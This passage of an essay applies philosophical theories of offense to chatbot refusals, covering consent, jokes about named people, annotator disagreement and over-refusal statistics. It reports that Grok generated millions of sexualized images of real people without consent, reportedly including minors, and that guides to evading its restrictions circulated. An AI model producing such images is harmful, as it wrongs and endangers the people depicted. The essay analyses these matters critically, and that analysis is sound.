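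But the worry about children is usually harm, not offense. The twelve-year-old might not be offended at all, since plenty of boys his age would be delighted by a revolting story about a decomposing corpse. Adults who object to giving a child pornography mostly fear that it will harm him, and the harm principle covers that fear directly. His parents may well be offended if they find the conversation, but they would be third parties who came across the text later, and their offense wouldn't show that he was distressed.

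Adults can also ask for something without knowing what it contains. A woman asks a chatbot to translate a stranger's message from a language she can't read, and it turns out to be a graphic sexual insult. She asked for the translation, but she had no way of knowing what the message said, so she didn't choose to risk that kind of offense.

The chatbot should still translate the message. She may need to know what it says in order to block or report the sender, and a refusal would leave her guessing. A short warning first lets her decide whether to read it, a choice she didn't have when she asked.

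A user who misjudges his own reaction has still chosen to risk being offended. For example, a student asks what happens to a body during its first month underwater and feels sick when he reads the answer. He knew the subject was gruesome when he asked, even though he now regrets asking. The same goes for a user who asks a chatbot to roast him, which OpenAI's published rules allow, and is hurt by one of the lines.

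### People who only hear about it

Some people will never see the man's joke but are still offended by the bare knowledge that chatbots tell jokes about their church. Feinberg gave this kind of offense very little weight. It deserves no more here, because a believer who objects to such jokes wherever people tell them would have the chatbot refuse a stranger's request for a text the believer will never read.

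A Catholic may have a better complaint if the chatbot mocks the Pope but declines every joke about the Dalai Lama. He can then object that the company treats his religion differently from others, even if no particular joke upsets him. The company could resolve this by having the chatbot write both kinds of joke or neither, so the complaint isn't a reason to refuse jokes about Catholicism as such.

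The developer's staff may find the joke embarrassing, or an operator (a business that has built a product on the developer's model) might think it would look terrible in a screenshot. These are real reasons to refuse, but they aren't reasons of offense in Feinberg's sense. His test protects audiences from actors, and a company that writes the joke counts as an actor. Its distaste is like that of a printer who turns down a job. Some employees read conversations for work, but they took the job knowing roughly what it involved.

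A company that refuses a request for its own reasons should therefore say so. "This service doesn't write sexual material" is honest and gives the user a reason to go elsewhere. The company misleads him if it suggests that the refusal protects him from a joke he asked for, or protects Catholics who would never have seen it.

### The orange tie

Simester and von Hirsch deny the assumption behind the discussion so far, that someone's dislike counts for something as long as he is there to feel it. They imagine a man who meets an acquaintance wearing a garish Day-Glo orange tie. "Day-Glo ties get on my nerves" may be true, but it is no complaint against the wearer, who has no general duty to spare other people's taste. To call the tie offensive, the man needs a further reason, for example that this is his birthday party and the wearer knows he hates orange, or that they are stuck in a submarine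 together for three months.

The two conclude that affront, their word for the unpleasant feeling, can justify a ban only if there is also a wrong. In their view, the wrong in offensive conduct is a failure to treat other people with due consideration and respect. Narayan (1990), in *Offensive Conduct*, had reached much the same definition, and argued that the seriousness of an offense depends on whether people have good reasons to take it, so counting the people who are upset isn't enough.

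Feinberg left such reasons out on purpose. He thought that people can seldom explain their disgust, and he wanted to keep his principle from turning into legal moralism. If the state has to decide whether people are right to be offended, it may end up deciding which harmless acts are immoral, and a liberal doesn't want it to punish people for those. Simester and von Hirsch answer that leaving the reasons out lets the majority impose its taste on everyone else.

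Commentators disagree about how far apart the two sides are. Pomona College's *Feinberg on Offense Notes for April 5*, written for a 2007 course, list as Feinberg's first restriction that the behavior must violate somebody's rights, but their writer admits to not understanding where those rights come from. Simester and von Hirsch offer an explanation. Feinberg says that anyone who produces an offended state in another person without justification or excuse commits a wrong, but they think he then ignores the requirement for the rest of the book. If causing the feeling is enough for a wrong, requiring a wrong excludes very little behavior.

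Their two main examples are insult and exhibitionism. An insult is wrong because people have a claim, based on human dignity, against deliberately demeaning treatment. The conduct has to *be* insulting, for example because the speaker means it as grossly derogatory and others understand it that way. It isn't enough that somebody feels insulted, since anything might have that effect. An insult is still an insult if the person laughs it off without any distress.

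Exhibitionism is a less obvious case. A man trying to read his newspaper in the park can't concentrate because a couple is having noisy sex on the grass nearby. Simester and von Hirsch describe this as privacy in reverse. People have an interest in keeping others out of their intimate lives, and also in not being dragged into other people's. On this account, exhibitionism can't happen without a witness. Feinberg, by contrast, thinks the absence of an audience greatly weakens the case for a ban, but admits that enough people upset by the very thought of an act could in principle still justify one.

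An erotic story that a chatbot writes for an adult who asked for it therefore isn't exhibitionist, however explicit it is, since nobody is involved against their will. But they also point out that a dinner guest may rightly take offense if the host exposes himself, even in his own home. A private setting doesn't excuse forcing something intimate on a person who didn't invite it. A chatbot does something fairly similar when a user asks for help with a cover letter and it replies with an innuendo.

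Both wrongs depend on conventions about what is rude or indecent, which vary from place to place. Nudity breaks such a convention on a public bus but not on a nudist beach, although some people may be just as upset by it there. Simester and von Hirsch argue that a convention supports a complaint only if it serves a worthwhile purpose. If a town still had a convention against people of different races touching in public, a mixed couple who held hands would affront many people without doing anything offensive. This deals with the racist onlooker more neatly than Feinberg's approach does, because the onlooker's feelings are never weighed. But somebody has to decide which conventions are worthwhile, and that is the sort of judgment Feinberg hoped to avoid.

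Their argument doesn't fully apply to chatbots, because it relies partly on the fact that punishment censures people, and a refusal punishes nobody. But refusals often carry some censure too. A chatbot that calls a request "hateful" or "inappropriate" is in effect telling the user that he has done something wrong, and it should be able to identify whom he has wronged.

A company also has milder options than refusal, and these need less justification. Ordinary distaste is a good enough reason for a chatbot to pick a clean joke when the user hasn't asked for a dirty one, since he loses almost nothing, but it is a poor reason to decline when he has asked. Asking who would be wronged seems about the right test for refusing a request because it is offensive.

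### Jokes about a named person

Suppose a user asks for a cruel limerick about Dana, a colleague whose presentations always run over. Unlike the man's joke about Catholicism, the limerick has a particular victim, and she didn't consent to it.

If he plans to post the limerick in the office group chat, it is an insult in the full sense that Simester and von Hirsch describe. He means it to demean Dana, and her colleagues will understand it that way. His consent is irrelevant because Dana is the one wronged. She can hardly avoid the limerick without leaving the group chat or the job. The chatbot has a good reason to decline, or to offer him something about long presentations that leaves Dana out.

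If he reads the limerick alone and deletes it, it is more like a rude remark in a diary. He has expressed contempt for Dana, but not to her or anyone else. It would be a little priggish to say she has a claim against his private grumbling, which may even help him be civil to her the next morning. The chatbot usually can't tell whether he plans to keep the limerick to himself. It can look for signs that he doesn't, such as a request to make it short enough for a text message, and spite may matter separately. Without such signs, Dana's possible offense seems a weak reason to refuse.

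Public figures have even less protection from ridicule. Simester and von Hirsch accept that people may have to put up with insults to keep political debate free, so a chatbot should readily write a limerick mocking a senator's voting record. But a limerick containing the false claim that she takes bribes would damage her reputation, which is a harm, even if she never read it.

### The Grok images

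The clearest recent example of chatbot output that wronged real people came from Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of Musk's social network X could give Grok a photo of a real person and tell it to undress or sexualize them. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* notes that ordinary photos posted online were enough, and that the targets included celebrities, politicians and reportedly minors. Much of this wasn't private, since Grok posted the results on X.

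Nobody knows exactly how many sexualized images Grok posted, but estimates run into the millions. The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that at least 1.8 million of Grok's posts, or 41 percent, contained sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, put the total for men, women and children at about three million over eleven days. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of 20,000 sampled images were sexualized, and that CCDH scaled this up to the 4.6 million images Grok had made. CCDH estimated that about 23,000 of the sexualized images showed children, which works out to only about a hundred images in the sample.

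Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that the CCDH used an AI tool to sort the images and didn't look at the prompts. The total of three million therefore mixes altered photos of real people with pictures that Grok invented from written descriptions, so it isn't a count of victims. Even if only one image in a hundred showed a real person who hadn't agreed to it, that would still be 30,000 images.

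On January 9, xAI limited the editing of existing images to paying users, but this did little to solve the problem. Five days later, X restricted Grok's ability to undress real people. In June, Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported that Wired had still found dozens of non-consensual sexual images of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's own website, and that guides to evading the restrictions were circulating openly. In its stock market listing documents, SpaceX estimated the legal risks connected with Grok at more than 460 million euros.

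Regulators have not yet reached a verdict. Ofcom opened an investigation in January and by October was deciding whether X had met its legal duties, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). After X changed its age checks, Ofcom narrowed the rest of the case to illegal content and complaint handling. The European Union's investigation, which began on January 26 under the Digital Services Act, was still open in early December. The Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that in one of them X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item".

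Since December 2, 2026, the EU has banned the sale and use of AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*.

The officials involved hardly talk about offense. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) refers to "serious harm" and to gender-based violence. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who helped get the ban passed, said in the Parliament's *AI Act* announcement that the apps exist for "humiliating, degrading and objectifying" real people, most of them women. His description is very close to what Simester and von Hirsch mean by an insult.

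They are right to leave offense out of it. Imagine a woman whose colleagues pass around a sexualized picture of her that she never sees or hears about. She isn't offended, because nobody can be offended without feeling it. But the picture may change how they treat her and whether they take her seriously for a promotion, so it still harms her. If Grok had invented the woman in the picture, a prudish stranger might find it just as disgusting, but no real woman would have a complaint. The first woman's objection depends on what other people did to her, and has little to do with how much disgust the picture causes.

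A man who makes such a picture of a colleague and never shows it to anyone is a harder case, because unless the picture leaks, it may never set back her interests. Simester and von Hirsch, making a different point, describe a thief who takes a worthless old shirt that its owner has forgotten he owns. The theft makes no difference to the owner's life, but the thief has still wronged him. Similarly, the man has used his colleague's body for something she would never have agreed to, and it is no defense that she didn't notice. The EU ban fits this view, since it applies to the tool whether or not anyone publishes the result.

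The argument from consent can show at most that *offense* is no reason to refuse the man, since he asked for the picture and may be the only person who ever sees it. It has no bearing on harms and wrongs to people outside the conversation. A company that files both these pictures and jokes about the Pope under "offensive content" understates how serious the pictures are and overstates how serious the jokes are.

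### The model itself

The model may also be a party to a private conversation. In August 2025 Anthropic gave some of its Claude models the ability to end conversations with persistently abusive users. Anthropic said that the feature was meant for rare, extreme cases, and that it was highly uncertain whether its models have moral status. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argues that AIs aren't conscious and don't suffer. He has also warned against building AI that seems conscious, because people may come to believe that it suffers and campaign for it to have rights.

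If Suleyman is right that models aren't conscious, they can't be offended, since Simpson and Husak are surely correct that offense has to be felt. His warning about AI that seems conscious might be a good reason not to build such models, but it wouldn't show that none of them can suffer. If he is wrong about consciousness, a model could be about as captive an audience as there is, unless its maker lets it end the conversation. But there is no particular reason to think a joke about Catholicism would bother even a conscious model.

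## Extent, intensity and duration

Feinberg judged the magnitude of an offense by how many people would feel it (extent), how strongly (intensity) and for how long (duration). These are fairly easy to judge on a bus, because the passengers all see the same thing for the length of the ride. A chatbot's answer usually has only one reader, but the chatbot writes similar answers for a great many people.

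### One answer or a whole policy

If a man asks a chatbot for a crude joke about Catholicism and is the only person who reads it, the joke's extent is one person at most. But the chatbot would write much the same joke for anyone else who asked, and the largest chatbots have more than a billion users. A company can therefore count extent per answer or per policy, where a policy covers every request the chatbot would treat the same way.

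Counting offense per answer and counting it per policy can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose a million users a week type "tell me a joke", the chatbot tells each of them a dirty one, and one user in a hundred takes offense. Any single answer has a 99 percent chance of offending nobody, so the dirty joke seems fine. But the policy offends 10,000 people a week, and clean jokes would have spared them while depriving the other 990,000 of very little. Counting per policy is better here, because a risk small enough to ignore in one answer may matter when it is repeated a million times.

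Big numbers can also mislead. Suppose another million users ask for a crude joke about Catholicism, and again one in a hundred dislikes the result. It would be a mistake to weigh those 10,000 people against one man's wish for a joke, because that counts the offense per policy and the value per answer. Refusing everyone would disappoint the 990,000 who would have enjoyed it. (The 10,000 had also accepted the risk by asking for the joke.)

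The number would be much larger if the company counted everyone who would hate the joke on reading it. If a tenth of a billion users would, that is 100 million people, but nearly all of them have at most bare knowledge of such jokes.

### Two kinds of duration

Duration can mean how long the exposure lasts or how long the feeling lasts. For the passengers near the man with the slate, the two are nearly the same, since most of the annoyance stops when the noise does. Matthew Snyder's father only glimpsed the picketers' signs, but his distress lasted long afterward. Cohen-Almagor lists frequency separately from duration, which is useful for chatbots because a brief offense can recur.

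Three hours of gory horror on a bus would be far worse than three minutes, but a role-play in a chat continues only if the user keeps typing. After three hours, its length is good evidence that he is enjoying it.

A saved transcript stays available for years, but people see the text only if they open it. A user who rereads a passage that upset him has chosen to do so, and he can usually delete the transcript.

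A chatbot's memory of earlier chats is more troublesome. If a nurse asks in March how to clean maggots out of a wound, the chatbot might mention the maggots when she asks for a rice recipe in June. She agreed to read about them for her work, and that consent doesn't extend to a chat about cooking. This is no reason to refuse her question in March, but the chatbot shouldn't bring the subject up again unless it is relevant.

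An image can offend in a moment, though the feeling may last much longer. Viewers take in most of a picture at once, so they can't stop halfway as they could with a nasty paragraph. When Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) asked 637 people to rate AI-generated images for *Whose View of Safety?*, they showed only the written prompt until the rater chose to view the picture or skip it. A chatbot could likewise show only text until the user chooses to see the image.

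Rating studies reveal little about how long offense lasts. In *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024), participants each rated forty comments in a median time of 13 minutes, or about twenty seconds a comment. A rating made that quickly can record a first reaction, but it can't show whether the participant was still upset the next day.

### Measuring offensiveness

Researchers usually measure offensiveness by paying people, called annotators, to rate a large number of texts. They combine the ratings into one label for each text, usually by vote, and use the labels to train a classifier, a program that predicts the label for unrated texts. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, counted 48 that used a simple majority, 27 that brought in extra annotators and nine that discarded disputed texts. More than half of the datasets came with no information about who the annotators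 were.

For years the best-known classifier was Perspective API, a free tool from Google's Jigsaw unit for moderating comment sections. According to Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023), Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic also used it to check their models' output and remove harmful training data. In *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026), Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues call it the de facto standard for research on toxic language. Its last day will be December 31, 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

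Researchers don't all define hate speech the same way. Kiritchenko, Nejadgholi and Fraser (2020) pointed out in *Confronting Abusive Language Online* that some messages labeled as hate speech in one well-known dataset wouldn't have met the definition used in others. Hate speech is also narrower than offense in Feinberg's sense, because a text can disgust nearly everybody without expressing hatred of anyone.

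Counting votes also mixes up extent and intensity. Suppose ten people read two jokes. All ten find the first slightly rude and tick "offensive". One person finds the second devastating, and the other nine don't mind it. The first joke scores 100 percent and the second 10 percent, although only the second hurt anyone. Averaging ratings on a five-point scale only partly fixes this. If all ten people give the first joke a 2, while the second gets one 5 and nine 1s, the averages are 2 and 1.4, so the first still looks worse.

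The wording of the question matters too. Rastogi and colleagues asked raters how harmful they found each image and how harmful other people would find it. On average, they rated the harm to themselves lower. The raters came from thirty demographic groups, so they are unlikely to have all been tougher than everyone else, although people who agree to look at unpleasant images may be less sensitive than most. More probably, they overestimated how easily other people get upset. The same is likely to be true of offense. If so, a survey that asks whether *others* would mind a joke will tend to exaggerate the extent of the offense.

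### Who disagrees with whom

Reactions differ between countries. The D3CODE dataset contains ratings of about 4,500 English comments from 4,309 people in 21 countries, whom Davani and colleagues grouped into eight regions. One comment blamed feminism for transgender athletes and students. Majorities in North America, Latin America, Oceania and the Arab countries found it offensive, while majorities in Western Europe, sub-Saharan Africa and the two Asian regions didn't. Most people wouldn't predict this split, and it may partly be chance, since a region might have only three raters for a given comment.

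People from the same country also disagree a great deal. In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic and had three people from the relevant country judge whether each was sexist. The annotators disagreed on 34.1 percent of the comments. Given the same comments and written guidelines, the strictest Moroccan annotator called 55.3 percent sexist and the most lenient 33.2 percent.

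Demographics explain little of why people disagree about what is offensive. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, analyzed three datasets, including D3CODE, and found that no single trait, such as age or region, accounted for more than 6.2 percent of the variation in ratings of the same text. Two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people from different groups. *Who and What?* (2026) examined one of the same datasets and found that no annotator trait had a clear effect by itself and that the wording of the text mattered more.

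A user's age and nationality are a poor guide to whether he will mind a particular joke, because individuals within a group differ. Those individual differences cancel out in averages over many people, while group differences remain, so age and nationality might reasonably influence a company's default for a whole country.

Moral values may be a better guide than nationality to what people find offensive, but the evidence is mixed. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, reports that moral values influence judgments of offensiveness more than geography or culture does. However, Davani and colleagues found that raters grouped by region were generally more distinct than raters grouped by moral values.

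Researchers have paid less attention to annotators' politics. *Web(er) of Hate* found only three datasets that recorded political leanings. *Hope vs. Hate* (2025) reports partisan differences among 375 people who labeled comments on LGBTQ+ news, but they were looking for hopeful, supportive comments, so this is only indirect evidence about offense.

*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) compared how members of a targeted group and outsiders judged posts about that group. The study used 828 American annotators and 6,822 posts about eight groups, such as Muslims, women and Black people. Most posts were shown within an invented conversation. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5 percent of the posts, and when they did, outsiders more often called the post toxic. Posts about Asians were an exception, since outsiders tended to miss things that Asian annotators objected to.

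Members of a group also disagree with one another. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked 21 people to judge posts containing slurs that some members of their own communities have reclaimed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement ranged from 0.06 for the n-word to 0.21 for the b-word. The study was small and recruited through networks of AI researchers, so the exact figures may not generalize. But if even these fairly similar people agreed so little, a company can't settle the question by consulting one representative of each group.

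### What a majority vote removes

A majority vote gives a two-to-one split the same label as a unanimous verdict. For 16.1 percent of the comments in the Arabic dataset, only one of the three annotators found sexism, so the majority label is "not sexist." For another 18.1 percent, only one annotator found no sexism, so the label is "sexist." The vote therefore discards strict and lenient minority judgments about equally often.

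Classifiers then learn from the majority's labels. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines HateXplain, an older dataset in which three annotators labeled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. The annotators disagreed on 48.7 percent of the training posts. The disagreement probably wasn't just carelessness, because some pairs of annotators highlighted exactly the same words as evidence and still chose different labels. When the researchers trained three models on the data, about 70 percent of the predictions on disputed posts matched the majority label.

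The models were right about 80 percent of the time on undisputed posts and less than 60 percent of the time on disputed ones. Part of that drop is unavoidable, because the "right" answer to a disputed post was often decided by a two-to-one vote. The model trained on majority labels was still quite confident when it was wrong, which is more worrying.

One alternative is to train a model on how the annotators split, so that it learns "two out of three said sexist" instead of "sexist". Bazaid and Zubiaga found that this brought predictions closer to the annotators' judgments on disputed comments but made them somewhat worse on undisputed ones. Replacing the annotators with AI models doesn't remove the disagreement. Ferrara (2026), in *Cultural Targets, Structural Frames, Binding Morals*, found that models' agreement on what counts as hate was only about 0.42, on a scale similar to the one above.

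A company that relies on majority labels may therefore refuse jokes that most of their targets wouldn't mind and allow others that badly hurt a few people. Kiritchenko and colleagues' survey describes an early example. In 2019, researchers found that leading toxicity detectors were 1.5 times more likely to flag posts by Black writers as offensive.

### The standard person

Feinberg gives less weight to offense that stems from unusual sensitivity. This requires a standard for normal reactions, which is hard to set for a chatbot that people use in nearly every country.

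Crossed fingers mean good luck in the United States but can be deeply offensive to women in parts of Vietnam. In *Mind the Gesture*, Yerukola, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) collected 288 such gesture-country pairs from 85 countries. They asked models which gesture to use for purposes such as wishing someone luck abroad. GPT-4o, now an old model, got 82.8 percent of these questions wrong, often by defaulting to American gestures.

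The opposite mistake is to treat another culture's ordinary speech as offensive. Bazaid and Zubiaga found that GPT-5.6 Terra, a much newer model, tended to label religious advice about modest dress as sexist when the Arab annotators had not. Giving the model the annotators' definition reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

Whether a sensitivity counts as unusual also depends on the population considered. Horror at swastikas was common in Skokie because so many residents were Jewish. Jews make up about 0.2 percent of the world's population, so an equally intense reaction might seem rare among a billion chatbot users. It would be absurd to give Holocaust survivors' feelings less weight just because more people use the product.

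Narayan's *Offensive Conduct* offers a solution to this problem. She criticizes the law's use of a "standard person" because it neglects people whose interests differ from the norm, and argues that vulnerabilities shared by a group, including those society has created, should routinely be considered for protection. On her view, however rare each reaction is, a survivor's reaction to a swastika deserves more weight than one man's revulsion at boiled potatoes because the survivor has much better reasons for it.

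When a user says what he wants, a chatbot usually doesn't need to consider how the average person would react. If he asks for a crude joke that nobody else will see, his own tolerance matters far more than the average person's. The average person's reaction is mainly useful when the user hasn't said what he wants, and even then the relevant norm is usually local. For example, crossed fingers are an obscene gesture in Vietnam, so a one-sentence warning would help someone designing an advertisement for Hanoi much more than a refusal.

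This also helps answer whether a small group's intense offense should outweigh a majority's indifference. Suppose a manager asks for a joke to open a meeting, and the chatbot could make one about miscarriage or one about parking. The miscarriage joke might badly hurt one listener in fifty, and the others don't care which they hear. The chatbot should choose the parking joke, because the majority's indifference gives it no reason to prefer the other one. Even a very small minority's offense should therefore decide the choice.

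Simpson would worry that giving way like this teaches people to take offense more readily. That is a fair objection to protecting every group that complains loudly enough, and a good reason to ask, as Narayan does, whether the complaint has a decent basis. The objection is less convincing when giving way only means telling a different joke.

But this example depends mostly on the majority's indifference. A comedian who has had a miscarriage may want jokes about it for her act, and jokes about parking would be no use to her.

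## Ease of avoidance when a request can be rephrased

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls avoidability "the crucial component" of the offense principle. The passengers in Feinberg's bus example could avoid very little, but a chatbot's user can stop an answer halfway, ask for another or reword the request, all within a few seconds.

Being able to rephrase a request affects the case for refusing in three ways. Offense is easier to avoid, because a user who dislikes an answer can stop reading or ask for something milder. Refusing is also easier to justify because the user loses less, since he can reword the request and may still get what he wanted. But a refusal that he can undo by ordinary rewording prevents very little offense, which weakens the case for it.

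### Escaping an answer

Feinberg thought books should never be banned for being offensive, because a reader can close them. A chatbot user who finds a ghost story too gory after two paragraphs is better off, because he can ask for a less bloody version, whereas someone reading a horror novel has to give up the whole book.

He can only escape after he has read something, though. Justice Stevens's objection about running away after the first blow applies to the first answer in a chat, and particularly to a short one, since hardly anyone can stop a two-line joke before the punchline. Fortunately, a two-line joke is also over quickly. A ten-page story could upset him for much longer, but it gives him far more chances to stop. So the texts that are hardest to escape tend to be the ones that expose him for the shortest time. (A story that is charming for nine pages and then describes torture is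 an exception.)

Asking for another answer is a less reliable way to avoid offense than stopping. If users just press the button for a new joke, the next one may be worse. To steer the chatbot away from a subject, they have to say what they disliked, and a woman who has had a miscarriage may not want to explain to a chatbot why she would like jokes about something else.

Voice and images give less warning than text. A listener can't glance ahead to see where a joke is going, and a cook with her hands in dough may hear the end of it before she can interrupt. A picture appears all at once, so a user can only avoid the next one. Third parties are worst off because they didn't make the request and can't reword it. The caterers who received obscene limericks could delete them only after opening them.

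### What a refusal takes away

Under Feinberg's standard of alternative opportunities, the user's options as a speaker also matter when a chatbot declines a request. Simester and von Hirsch give the example of showing pornography only at home or in adult cinemas.

Someone who can reword his request seems to have an excellent alternative. Suppose a best man asks a chatbot for a filthy limerick about the groom and it refuses. He can ask for a cheeky one instead and have it ten seconds later. That burden is tiny compared with a fine, or even a trip across town to an adult cinema, so by this standard easy rewording favors refusing.

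But Feinberg was asking whether the actor could do the same thing with *less offense*. An adult cinema offends fewer people than a billboard because unwilling people don't see the film. If the best man rephrases his request and gets the limerick that the chatbot had declined to write, it will offend the same guests just as much.

If the second limerick is milder, it will offend fewer guests, but whether it is a real alternative depends on why the user wanted the first. A best man with two grandmothers in the audience may well prefer the milder one, whereas Cohen would not have wanted politer wording on his jacket.

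Comedians raised a similar problem in *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024), a study of chatbots as comedy-writing tools. They expected to produce some offensive material in early drafts and discard it themselves, and they complained that the filters took that decision away from them. A writer at that stage may need to see the bad version to tell what is wrong with it, so a milder answer isn't much of a substitute.

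### What a refusal prevents

Feinberg's principle supports a ban only if the ban is probably an effective and necessary way to prevent offense. Suppose a chatbot declines to tell a joke about the Pope, the user rephrases the request slightly, and the chatbot tells him the same joke. The refusal has only delayed the joke by a few seconds, so it is hard to call it effective.

A refusal can be worthwhile even if some users get around it, just as a ban on late-night drilling is worth having even if some neighbors ignore it. Some users will drop a request after one refusal. This matters most when the request is an impulse and fulfilling it would hurt someone else. An employee who asks at midnight for an abusive email to his boss may be glad in the morning that the chatbot declined, and the boss would be spared the abuse. A determined employee will reword the request or write the email himself.

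Necessity is usually the harder condition to meet, because a chatbot can often add a notice, offer something milder or ask what the user has in mind.

(This reasoning is about offense. If a request is dangerous and rewording undoes the refusal, the company should fix the refusal, because it still has a good reason to prevent the harm.)

A company that defends a refusal by saying that users can simply reword their request concedes that the refusal prevents little. If it instead claims that the refusal does keep offensive jokes from people, it has to count what everyone who wanted one has lost.

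Which consideration matters more depends largely on what the reworded request produces. If the result is milder and serves the user just as well, the refusal has reduced the offense and taken only a few seconds of his time, so the small burden is a good argument for refusing. The office limerick that leaves Dana out is an example if the user only wants to complain about long presentations.

If a user can get the same text by rewording his request, the refusal prevents almost nothing, so it is pointless even though it barely inconveniences him. If rewording fails, the refusal is effective but the user loses what he asked for, so the refusal needs as strong a justification as it would if he had only one attempt.

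### A thousand requests for a dark joke

To see how these effects combine, suppose a thousand people ask a chatbot for a dark joke. Its joke would offend 20 of them, and the other 980 would enjoy it.

Suppose the chatbot refuses everyone. If the 20 give up, the refusal spares all of them. If 60 percent of the other 980 reword the request and get the joke, 588 people have to ask twice and 392 get nothing.

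Suppose the chatbot instead shows a one-line notice that the joke is about a dead child, and waits for the user to tap before revealing it. If half of the 20 choose not to tap, the notice spares 10 people. The 980 still get their joke after reading one extra line.

Compared with the notice, refusing spares ten more people two unpleasant lines, but it leaves 392 people without a joke and wastes 588 turns. Refusing seems the worse choice, especially since all 20 asked for a dark joke and their offense therefore counts for less under the Volenti standard.

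The comparison also overstates how many people the refusal spares. None of the 20 know yet that the joke would offend them. They asked for a dark joke like everyone else, so there is little reason to expect them to give up more readily. If 60 percent of them also reword their requests successfully, 12 get the joke and take offense, and refusing spares only 8.

| Policy | Spared, of the 20 | Lose a turn, of the 980 | Get no joke, of the 980 |
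|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse, and the 20 all give up | 20 | 588 | 392 |
| Refuse, and the 20 reword like everyone else | 8 | 588 | 392 |
| Show a one-line notice | 10 | 0 | 0 |

If the 20 rephrase their requests like everyone else, the refusal fails Feinberg's necessity condition, because the notice spares more people and imposes a smaller burden. If they all give up, the refusal meets that condition, because the notice spares only half as many people as the refusal does, but the refusal's much larger burden still has to be justified.

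The figure of 60 percent matters less than it seems to. If the same share of people, *r*, reword successfully in both groups, refusing spares 20 × (1 − *r*) people and leaves 980 × (1 − *r*) without a joke. Unless everyone succeeds, that is 49 people without a joke for each person spared. Easier rewording reduces both numbers by the same proportion, and it adds wasted turns.

A refusal does better only if the people it would protect are more likely than others to give up. That could happen if they learn from the refusal what they would have read. Someone who learns that the joke was about a dead child may decide that she doesn't want it. But then the refusal is working as a notice, and she could have learned the same thing from an actual notice without anyone else having to ask twice.

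The balance would change if the joke offended 700 of the 1,000, but then the joke would be badly chosen and the chatbot should pick another. Even with only 20 people at risk, another policy would burden users less than refusing. The chatbot could start with a moderately dark joke, say about an undertaker, and tell a grimmer one if the user asks. Everyone would get a joke, and only the people who wanted a grimmer one would have to type again. The ease of rewording a request is therefore a much better argument for a mild first answer than for a refusal.

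### How consistently chatbots treat different wordings

How often rewording works depends partly on how consistently a chatbot treats requests with the same meaning. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) generated five rewordings of each of 2,000 harmless requests of the kind that models sometimes mistake for risky ones, which left about 10,000 prompts after filtering. They compared each refusal with the most similar prompts that the same model had answered, and counted how many refusals clashed sharply with those answers.

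A model can refuse fairly often without being arbitrary about it. Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, refused 4.7 percent of the prompts, but only 0.4 percent of those refusals clashed with its treatment of similar prompts. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-3.5 refused 6.3 percent of the prompts, and 41.3 percent of those refusals clashed. The later o3 refused 8.2 percent, with 29.7 percent of refusals clashing, and GPT-4o-mini refused 3.8 percent, with 6.1 percent clashing.

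These percentages are hard to interpret exactly. The measure of a clash combines differences in word meaning with differences in how predictable each prompt is to the model, and the paraphrase test was loose enough that some rewordings may have changed the meaning. The models are also all more than a year old.

Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, used material closer to mere offense. They asked 16 open models how offensive a text would be to, for example, a Black person or a Christian, and worded the task in nine ways. Rating an insult is harmless, but the models refused 14.7 percent of the time on average, compared with 1.4 percent when asked to judge whether one sentence followed from another.

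Wording made some difference. Llama 3 8B refused 55 percent of the rating requests when the wording let it answer freely, compared with 23 percent overall. But wording mattered less than the other things the study varied, and the choice of model mattered most. Llama 2 13B refused 87 percent of the rating requests, while the newer Qwen 2.5 32B refused none, so for this harmless task, switching chatbots would have affected a user's chance of being refused far more than rephrasing the request.

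When a refusal depends on wording, people who are good with words can avoid it more easily. A native English speaker can probably think of five other ways to ask for a rude limerick, while someone writing in his third language may have only one.

### What users do after a refusal

Refusals are rare in ordinary use. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) sampled two public collections of chatbot conversations and found that refusals made up less than 1 percent of the answers in WildChat and about 2.5 percent in LMSYS.

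Refusals are much more common when the request might offend someone. In *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026) examined 275,635 story requests in WildChat, whose users got free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for letting researchers publish their chats. The models, now old, refused about 23 percent of the requests with sexual, fetish or bodily humor content and 1.9 percent of the others.

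After a model refused a sensitive request, 17 percent of the next prompts were the same text, sent again within two hours. After an answer, the figure was 8 percent, presumably because some users wanted another version of the story. For the average user, resending a refused request unchanged produced an answer about 36 percent of the time, so some of these refusals were evidently due to chance.

These figures can't confirm or refute the invented 60 percent, because the 17 percent leaves out requests that users reworded, and users who gave up after a refusal sent no next prompt to count.

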